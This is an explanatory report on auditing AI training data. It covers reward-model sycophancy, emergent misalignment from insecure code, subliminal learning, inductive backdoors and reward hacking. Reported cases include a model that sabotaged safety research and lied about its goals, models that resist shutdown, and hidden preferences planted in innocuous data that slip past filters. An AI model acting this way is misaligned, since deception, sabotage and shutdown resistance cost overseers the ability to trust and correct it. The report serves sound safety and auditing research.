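To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response used lists, it won 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4 percent. They suggest that the reward models turned slight imbalances like these into stronger preferences.

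Part of this apparent exaggeration comes from counting only which response scored higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 54.4 percent corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this advantage would score the jargon-filled version higher in every otherwise identical pair, so the count would be 100 percent even though the model had represented the training data correctly. An auditor should therefore ask for the score differences as well as the number of wins. Even this small advantage could matter, because reinforcement learning can amplify it.

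People and reward models often had opposite preferences, and counting wins cannot explain why. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. One possible reason, according to Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two responses. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were also different from those whose preferences had trained the reward models.

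For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they conflicted with the majority in 40.6 percent of pairs. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would have missed that the models and people favored flattery in different pairs.

A reward model's scores can differ from raters' choices without being wrong. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a developer whose specification forbids flattery should want a reward model that sometimes scores the other version higher. The auditor needs to compare the scores with the specification as well as with human judgments.

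Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding comparisons in which an exaggerated response lost. The overall conflict rate fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with large improvements for jargon and vagueness. But the rate for sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the reward models had already favored flattery slightly less than people did. A reader of the added comparisons would have correctly concluded that the researchers wanted to discourage flattery, but would have had to test the reward models to learn how much they had changed.

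The same kind of test works on AI graders. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the rewritten pairs, and the models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. Those models are old, but an auditor could run the pairs through a current grader with the developer's own grader prompt.

### The base model under the reward model

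A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons may start from different ones. If the longer responses in those comparisons are also the ones with compliments, tendencies left over from pretraining could determine whether a reward model favors compliments or length. Both reward models would fit the data equally well but could score a short response containing a compliment very differently.

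Two reward models can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many comparisons. Movva and colleagues trained reward models from Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and these correctly predicted 68.6 and 68.7 percent of Community Alignment's held-out choices. If the two never made the same mistake, they would disagree on nearly 63 percent of comparisons. Their errors probably overlap a great deal, but the accuracy figures alone can't establish that.

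The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had the same training data and came from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Bharadwaj and colleagues' headline results are averages across the four models, so they don't show how much of the bias came from the shared data and how much from each base model. It would be more informative to train several base models on identical data and report each one's score differences on the same rewritten pairs.

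This uncertainty is a reason for auditors to ask for the reward model the developer used. An auditor with only the preference data could train a substitute, but a preference found in the substitute might come from its base model. Training several substitutes on different base models would help, since a preference that appears in all of them is more likely to come from the data.

### From public datasets to a developer's files

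Statistical analysis can give a better description of what the ratings rewarded than rater guidelines can, because the guidelines don't include preferences that raters developed on their own. It provides much weaker evidence of what the developer intended. A developer that trained on LMArena votes would have rewarded unsafe responses even if nobody at the company wanted them. Likewise, OpenAI did not intend the flattery that followed when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training.

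Other records could show what the developer knew. If its files included an earlier analysis that identified the votes against refusals, and the developer trained on those votes unchanged, it could not claim to have been unaware of the problem. Relabeled comparisons would be evidence that the developer had tried to fix the problem.

Most of the tests so far used public data. Djuhera and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models don't disclose their preference data. That data may be harder to analyze than LMArena's, since contractors who follow a detailed guide may leave fewer obvious patterns than members of the public who vote as they please. It could also be more informative if it includes rater codes, timestamps and the version of the guide in force.

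Both methods can miss rare preferences. By default, the algorithm of Findeis and colleagues discards any principle relevant to less than 10 percent of comparisons, which could remove a rule about children or medical advice. The sparse autoencoder has no such cutoff, but it has only 32 features for the whole dataset. When Movva and colleagues raised the number to 128 on Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct features instead of 24, along with many more duplicates. Even with 128 features, 250 comparisons that favor promoting a product would be unlikely to get a separate feature among a million others. An auditor could apply the method separately to comparisons about shopping, where the same 250 would make up a much larger share.

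## Experiments in which training data changes behavior it never mentions

An auditor who analyzes every comparison about shopping can learn which recommendations raters rewarded, but not whether the training also changed other behavior, such as how the model talks about politics. In several experiments since 2025, a person could have read and understood every training record and still wrongly predicted how the model would behave.

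### Insecure code and poisonous recipes

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They had discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They started with a GPT model that was already helpful and harmless, then trained it on examples in which the assistant answered requests for code with code that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that the resulting model deceived people, gave malicious advice and, in one example, praised the Nazis.

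The control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users had a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, and the two models differed only because of what the users had asked for. An auditor who scanned only the assistant's answers would have found the same flaws in both datasets and expected both models to write insecure code, with no sign that one would also praise the Nazis.

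Evans doesn't claim to have a full explanation, but his leading guess is that the training changes the model's concept of the character it is playing. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would be an odd character, and the model's pretraining data probably contains few like it. A generally malicious character also fits the examples and is probably more common in that data. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

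Evans's team also tried mixing good examples in with the bad ones. They trained a model on recipes that included a harmful ingredient only if they contained fish or seafood. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested things like stealing cargo from ships.

Reading the recipes would have given an auditor a reason to ask about the sea, even if the auditor had not guessed that poisoned fish could lead to advice about theft. A tester who knew nothing about the recipes would have had little reason to ask. Training data can therefore help an auditor choose test questions even when it is a poor guide to the answers.

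### Harmless facts that identify a villain

An expert could have found something wrong in the insecure code and the recipes. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues used data without even that clue. They fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models sometimes answered questions on other subjects as if they were living in the nineteenth century. Anyone reading the data would probably have expected the models to learn only the old bird names.

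Another dataset contained 90 biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as his favorite music, but left out his name and politics. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. Evans reports a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text.

A filter that judges records separately would pass all 90 facts, because each one, such as a liking for Wagner, fits many people. Evans concedes that a person who read them together might guess whom they describe, but an obscure historical figure would be harder to identify. Random sampling would help little because it is poor at finding rare records. An auditor would do better to give a language model large groups of related records and ask what kind of person would have written them all.

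The experiment shows that a developer can't establish that a dataset is safe by checking each record on its own. The researchers chose these facts because they pointed to one person, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary datasets contain such a pattern by chance.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

*Subliminal Learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues published in July 2025, describes a side effect of data that appears to have no meaning at all. The main experiment has five steps:

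1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, an instruction to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

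The student names the owl more often than it did before training. Someone who read the training data would have seen rows of numbers and predicted, at most, that the model would become good at continuing them.

The result matters to auditors because developers train models on text that other models wrote. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarizes a more worrying version, in which training on aligned-looking reasoning from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned. People can also deliberately hide a preference in ordinary-looking data, and human readers and AI filters sometimes miss it.

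Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens. Much of the dispute concerns the settings of low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which changes a table of weights as follows:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is a table of original weights, B and A are two much thinner tables, α scales what they add to W₀, and the rank r sets how thin B and A are. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

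In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers at different LoRA ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, with weaker effects at higher and lower ranks. Neither preference transferred under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect was a fragile product of LoRA settings. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that other researchers also found the effect only under low-rank training, but considered that dependence part of how the effect works, not an artifact.

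In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the peak in the middle ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but the lowest ranks needed a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, students trained at the lowest ranks picked up the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student.

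Full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists also passed on the preference strongly, so LoRA isn't necessary. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little data and many adjustable weights can memorize the lists. Restricting the weights or adding more lists makes memorizing harder, and learning a preference for cats may then be the simplest way to fit the data. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in a coherent student, so 87 percent is closer to the maximum an auditor should expect than to a typical result.

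In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a shift in the teacher's activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads text. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, which the researchers measured by subtracting the average activations without the instruction from the average with it. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

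This account also predicts which preferences students will learn. Blank and colleagues added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to the original model, and students tended to learn to prefer the animals that this made more popular with the model. For four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the shift did not change the model's answers, and subliminal learning also failed. An auditor with the original model could run the same test, but only for preferences the auditor had already thought of.

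A student may learn to mention what its teacher cares about without learning whether the teacher likes it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked what animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42 percent of answers, students of the cat-haters in 39 percent, and the original model in 8 percent. The students had mainly learned to mention cats. The teacher's attitude mattered more for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite in 65 percent of answers when their teacher loved it and 3 percent when their teacher hated it.

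Even a strong effect can be easy to miss in testing. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of each conversation) that introduced it as ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9 percent of its answers about its favorite animal mentioned wolves, but with a different system prompt, only 0.9 percent did. Feng and colleagues report that some students avoid naming an animal when asked directly but mention it in answers to everyday questions.

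Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of AI-written data consider how the developer will use it, because the same lists can have almost no effect under one training setup and a large effect under another. An auditor needs to know which model wrote the data, which model trained on it, and with what settings and system prompt. Whether the two models share a starting model matters most, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between models with different starting models.

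A student's weights may reveal more than its training data. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in each student's weights into the words those changes made more likely, and could identify the teacher's favorite topic for nearly every student. The topics had short names, such as owls and polka dots. The method might do much worse with a tendency to flatter people, which isn't tied to any single word.

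### Rewarding a model for cheating

Reinforcement learning can cause side effects even when nobody has written a bad example. When the reward depends on passing automatic tests, a model sometimes passes them without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training to examine what else a model learns when it is rewarded for such cheating.

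The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways. According to Evans, when Anthropic had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

An auditor who read only the tasks would have seen ordinary programming exercises. An experienced programmer might have learned from the test programs how to cheat, and the logs of attempts would have shown the model doing it. An auditor who read those logs would naturally have predicted more cheating on programming tests, but sabotage of safety research would have been much harder to predict. An auditor who dismissed the cheating as a technical nuisance would have missed its importance.

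Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted weakened the link between cheating and wider misbehavior. The insecure-code control worked in much the same way. A model that has permission to use an exploit is following its instructions rather than practicing disobedience.

An October 2025 post on Anthropic's blog describes an example of inoculation prompting. Researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. Such prompts may be a safety measure, but an auditor could mistake them for proof that the developer wanted a dishonest model.

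The likelihood ratio shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of developers who want a model to cheat have such an instruction in their files, and 40 percent of those trying to prevent cheating do too. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer wants cheating, finding the instruction raises it to only about 14 percent. The auditor can still test the developer's explanation by asking whether the instruction also appears in the released model's prompts, and whether the developer trained a comparison model without it.

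An instruction that gives an innocent explanation for bad behavior in the training data may not fully prevent emergent misalignment. When Evans's team tested this remedy, the models behaved almost perfectly in ordinary tests, but the misbehavior often came back when a prompt resembled the training examples. An auditor who finds permissive instructions in the files should therefore test the finished model on prompts that resemble the examples containing them.

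### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

An auditor who obtained every post-training record could still miss the influence of pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects how it behaves as an AI system. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added AI-written stories, news articles and research papers in which an AI faced a dilemma and acted either well or badly. The added text made up about 1 percent of the total.

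The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developer's stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some dilemmas came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents described similar situations. The others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article dilemmas | Misaligned choices, textbook dilemmas |
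|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The rate fell from 45 to 9 percent on the article dilemmas, each of which had about 2,800 matching documents in which an AI chose well. It fell just as steeply on the textbook dilemmas, which had no matching documents, so the drop probably wasn't only due to training on the dilemmas used in the test.

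Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. An auditor with only the post-training records would have received the same files for both models, despite the 25-percentage-point difference in their behavior. This is an example of underspecification, which Cen and Alur raised as a problem in principle.

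Even an auditor who has the pretraining text could wrongly predict the effect of the documents about badly behaved AI. They made the model's behavior slightly worse at first, but after post-training it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct in later training.

OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger and more capable model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini, and got much weaker results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of the model. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, one version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. On the dilemmas from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected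 order, but with smaller differences.

The order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversations, the two versions that had read about AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI. In tests where the model acted through software tools, all three had about the same average score.

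The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, which it acknowledges may have been too few, while Tice and colleagues used roughly 5.5 billion in their main experiment. OpenAI's later training also focused on mathematics and programming and included no safety training. Adding the documents late is probably not the main reason, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 10 percent of pretraining. For now, finding many stories about treacherous AI in the pretraining text gives an auditor a reason to run more tests, but little basis for predicting the results.

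OpenAI suggested another approach, teaching models about their own specification. Anthropic tried something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), training models to understand the content of their specification before alignment training. Anthropic reports that this shaped and improved how the models generalized from alignment training.

If so, the same fine-tuning examples can affect different models differently. Suppose a developer trains two models on conversations in which the assistant gives honest criticism of short stories. A model that has already learned a specification with a general rule against flattery might also become franker about business plans, while one that has learned only a rule about literary criticism might not. An auditor would need to know what data each model had previously been trained on to predict which one would praise a bad business plan.

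### How typical these cases are

Like leaked guidelines, these experiments are a selected sample. Researchers look for surprising side effects and publish the ones they find, often using datasets that no developer would choose for a product. Most training works roughly as intended. Evans himself counts today's helpful chatbots as a success for existing methods. An auditor who reads thousands of polite, accurate answers in a fine-tuning file can usually expect a polite, accurate model.

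Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is itself predictable. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 prompts from real users. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training data, using the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt and the average training prompt

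Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ranking. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

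The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote false medical advice as computer code with the same falsehoods, and made similar changes to other datasets. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The researchers suggest this is because advice resembles the questions people use to test for misalignment. An auditor who recorded only what the examples claimed would have missed this difference.

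They also dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence against Evans's explanation.

Li and colleagues' main correlation probably overstates how well distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results for the best-performing network layer. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change the harmfulness score, and distance did not reliably predict those changes. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their account does not cover the reward-hacking results.

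Other work suggests that published rates of emergent misalignment need careful reading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the test questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behavior. A low overall rate can also hide a large change in one kind of behavior.

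Rare side effects can matter in a product with many users. Evans gives the example of a billion people using ChatGPT each month with a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behavior. If each person ran that risk once, about a million people a month would encounter it. An auditor looking for such behavior could use the distance measure to choose which questions to test first. The measure requires the training data and the original model. It ranks questions by how likely they are to produce misaligned behavior if the training has caused any, but it doesn't show whether a new dataset will cause it.

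## Tests of auditors who predict behavior from training data

The experiments with insecure code and outdated bird names show that data can have side effects a careful reader would not expect, but they don't measure how often readers predict the effects wrongly. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asking what each one would do to a model trained on it.

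### Researchers reading 64 datasets

An automated search wrote, rewrote or selected about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers for each dataset, and kept the datasets that made a small model more likely to show a chosen behavior. The eight behaviors included resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the nineteenth century and recommending academic careers.

Of the 25 people who took part, four failed an attention check that used a dataset openly displaying a behavior. The other 21, most of them PhD students, made 168 predictions. For each dataset, they saw ten examples, could open all 150, and chose one of the eight behaviors from a list. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and looked beyond the first ten examples about a third of the time.

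The researchers named the targeted behavior in 21 percent of their predictions. Random guessing would have scored 12.5 percent.

After the study, Ye and colleagues realized that this scoring was too strict, because many datasets induced behaviors besides the targeted one. They trained the model on each dataset twice more and counted every behavior that rose above its normal level both times. Each dataset induced at least one extra behavior, and the average was about four of the eight, so a random guess would be correct about half the time. Under this broader scoring, the researchers were right 63 percent of the time.

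The same datasets went to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which did much better.

| Predictor | Named the targeted behavior | Named any behavior the dataset induced |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| 21 researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | 67% |

The last row is a calculation from the study's figures. Because 43 of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist a shutdown, someone who predicted this every time without reading anything would have beaten the researchers on the broader scoring. Ye and colleagues think the effect was so common because fine-tuning on their datasets made the model more willing to discuss its own shutdown instead of giving a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

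GPT-5.6 Sol made 192 predictions, three for each dataset, and named the targeted behavior in 57 percent of them. Its score rose to 86 percent when any behavior that the dataset induced counted as correct, largely because it often predicted that the model would resist a shutdown. It gave that answer in 64 of its 82 misses on the targeted behavior, and was correct in 44 of them. Only 12 of its other misses named a behavior that the dataset induced. The 57 percent is therefore better evidence than the 86 percent that it could infer behavior from the data. The researchers' correct answers on the broader scoring were spread over seven behaviors, so their score did not come from naming only the most common one.

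The comparison between people and the AI model is a little unfair to the people, because GPT-5.6 Sol had all 150 examples every time. An auditor who spends a whole day on each dataset might do better than one who spends two or three minutes. But a developer's files can contain millions of examples, which would leave an auditor far less time for each one.

The researchers were right more often when they reported more confidence, although they called most of their predictions educated guesses. They did worse on datasets that looked more natural. On the broader scoring, they beat chance by 22 points on the least natural third of the datasets and by 7 points on the most natural third.

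### What the score leaves out

The participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on a list of eight, but auditors have no such list. In a harder version of the task, Claude Opus 4.8 read each of the 6,575 datasets in the full collection and predicted up to four side effects. A second copy of the model compared these predictions with the targeted behavior and found a clear match for 19 percent of the datasets, a partial match for 37 percent, a weak or ambiguous match for 25 percent, and no match for 19 percent.

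Some of the side effects were also small. One dataset begins with advice on thickening a beef stew, fixing a printer and identifying the architects of the Hagia Sophia. The search had selected it because training on it led the model to encourage self-harm, which three AI auditors failed to predict. After training, 5 of the model's 80 test responses showed the behavior to any degree. Any encouragement of self-harm matters in a product, but a reader could hardly have predicted it from examples like these.

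When Ye and colleagues retrained the model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66 percent passed the test for their targeted behavior again. Most of those that failed had shown weak effects the first time. If a reader had predicted no side effect for one of these datasets, the first training run would have contradicted the prediction, but the reader would have been right after the second.

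The later version also has a stricter test, because the researchers found that ordinary post-training data was enough to make some behaviors count as induced. A dataset now has to raise the behavior it is said to induce well above the level in 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data. The human study used the looser test, so some of its "side effects" may be what this model does after any small fine-tuning run, and an auditor could not learn that from reading a particular dataset.

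There is still some reason to think that readers could improve. When the researchers trained five other models on the datasets, 72 percent of the datasets raised the targeted behavior in all five. This suggests that most of the effects did not depend on peculiarities of the original model, which would have been hard to predict from the text. But the side effects that were hardest to predict from the data also depended more on which model was trained. Only 53 percent of the datasets that all three AI auditors had misjudged affected all five models, compared with 84 percent of those that all three had judged correctly.

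### Predicting whether anything will go wrong

An auditor needs to know whether a dataset will have any side effect before asking which one. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether auditors can predict this, using more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as sycophancy and deception. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase one of these behaviors more than harmless training would.

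Two leading AI models did about as well as chance at predicting whether training on a dataset would increase a behavior. Given 100 examples from the dataset and a description of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent, on a test in which the behavior increased in exactly half the cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's much better result in the study by Ye and colleagues came from a different task, in which a change was known to have occurred and the model only had to identify it.

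Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by dividing the question into parts:

1. An AI agent searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns.
2. An AI reader uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes a model toward each of the 16 behaviors. The score for the behavior in question is the "push", and the highest of the 16 scores is the "breadth".
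3. The researchers look up how often the behavior increased in earlier training runs with other datasets (the "history").
4. They measure how often the untrained model already shows the behavior (the "starting rate").

A logistic regression then combines the four numbers:

P(behavior increases) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁·push + w₂·breadth + w₃·history + w₄·starting rate)))

The researchers fitted the weights, w, to the results from 12 weaker models and tested the formula on five stronger models and on new datasets. Given one case in which the behavior increased and another in which it didn't, the formula assigned the first a higher probability about 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the best AI model that answered the question directly.

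The probabilities were also fairly accurate. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the behavior increased and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The behavior increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22 percent would score about 0.17. The formula scored 0.134.

Most of this success came from reading the data. Of the numbers taken from the data, the formula relied almost entirely on breadth. The starting rate, the only number that required access to the model, did worse than guessing when used alone. When the researchers put the same four numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula, though its probabilities were much less accurate. It evidently lacked a good way to turn 100 raw examples into a forecast. An auditor who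 uses an AI model to read data should therefore ask it specific questions about patterns in the examples before asking what the finished model will do.

The datasets were also easier to read than Ye and colleagues' datasets. Ten of the 32 contained examples of one kind of bad behavior in one subject area, such as sycophantic business advice, and most of the others were harmless or mixed public post-training data with bad examples. The bad examples could get past an automatic content filter, but an attentive reader could still spot them, and the difficult part was predicting how far the bad behavior would spread.

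Chen and colleagues measured behavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice among four responses may not match what it does in conversation. This problem arose when they used their method to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public post-training dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining conversations showed the smallest increase in bad behavior or tied for the smallest. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the score for concerning behavior rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference small enough to be noise.

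### Using the model's activations

If the effect of a dataset depends partly on the model, an auditor might learn more by running the data through the model than by reading it. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quick way to do this that uses the model's activations and needs no training.

The untrained model reads each of the n training examples, and the auditor records the activations hᵢ at the last word of each one. The average is a summary of the dataset:

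h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The auditor then asks the model a test question, such as who its favorite leader is, and adds the summary to the activations a that the question produces:

new activations = a + α · h

The number α sets the strength of the addition. In an invented example with two activations, the dataset's average is (0.2, −0.1), the question's activations are (1.0, 0.5), and α is 2. Adding twice the average gives new activations of (1.4, 0.3), which the model uses to answer the question. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, and the method changes every layer. If the altered model names Ronald Reagan more often, the auditor predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

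Wang and colleagues tried this on datasets that secretly taught a preference for pandas, New York City, Reagan or the UK. The table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, that named each favorite.

| Favorite | Before training | Predicted after training | Actual after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
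| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The researchers describe these predictions as reliable, but only the ones for pandas and the UK were close. The method correctly predicted that the model would name Reagan more often, but it predicted 22 percent of the time, and the model named him almost every time. For New York, the method predicted the wrong direction of change.

A control run helps explain the error. Training on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8 percent, so something about the fine-tuning itself made the model name the city less often. The method may have detected a slight lean toward New York in the data, but it could not predict the effects of the rest of the training.

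A keyword search and GPT-4o, used as an AI reader, detected nothing in any of the four datasets. This is limited evidence for using activations, because people and language models had already removed every example with a visible connection to the target, leaving very little for a reader to find. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones might do better.

The choice of α is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. An auditor can't do that, because nobody knows which result is best until the model has been trained. The prediction depends heavily on α. With a summary of four Reagan examples, the method predicted 15.6 percent at α = 1 and 17.6 percent at α = 2, but zero at α = 3, where the additions are large enough to make the model write nonsense.

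One of the safety tests raises a further doubt. Before training on the dataset, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of the test prompts. Adding the dataset's summary at α = 2 raised this to 47.25 percent, which became the prediction, but actual training on the data raised it only to 41.85 percent. Subtracting the same summary also raised the rate, to 48.00 percent. If the data pushed the model toward unsafe answers, subtracting its summary should have made the model safer. The simpler explanation is that any disturbance of this size weakened the model's safeguards.

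The method saves time, but an auditor who has both the data and the original model can often do better by fine-tuning the model and observing the effect. The panda prediction took about 7 minutes of processor time, while fine-tuning and testing took 42. A prediction would be more useful for training runs that take weeks, but the longest run the researchers timed took about two hours.

Other methods look for particular traits. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, then measure how far the training examples point in that direction. This is more specific than an average over everything in the data, but the auditor must name the trait beforehand. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) deals with preference data. According to Chen and colleagues,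 its method uses sparse autoencoders and probes (small classifiers that read activations) to predict what post-training will teach and to adjust what the model learns. All of these methods require access to a model's internals, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outsiders.

### Agents that read the data and question the model

An auditor can also wait until the model has been trained and use the data to decide how to test it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated this kind of audit in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. Some customers might use such a service to remove the model's safeguards. They built an agent from Claude Sonnet 4 that could read the customer's data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and score the job's risk from 0 to 10.

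They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, and audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. The harmful jobs were hard to catch because their data passed an automatic content filter and most of the resulting models behaved well on a standard safety test. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that the agent flagged when the researchers set the threshold to allow either no false alarms or one in the 100 audits of harmless jobs.

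| What the agent could use | Flagged with no false alarms | Flagged with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and an AI summary of every example | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Data, questions and safety tests adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
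| All of these tools and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Access to the data made a large difference. An agent that could only question the models caught almost nothing, because it didn't know which questions would bring out the harmful behavior. An agent that read the data did better, but it looked at examples one at a time and could miss a few bad ones in a large file. Providing a summary of the whole file roughly doubled the detection rate, as did letting the agent design a safety test around patterns in the data. Letting an agent with the data also ask the models ordinary questions did not help.

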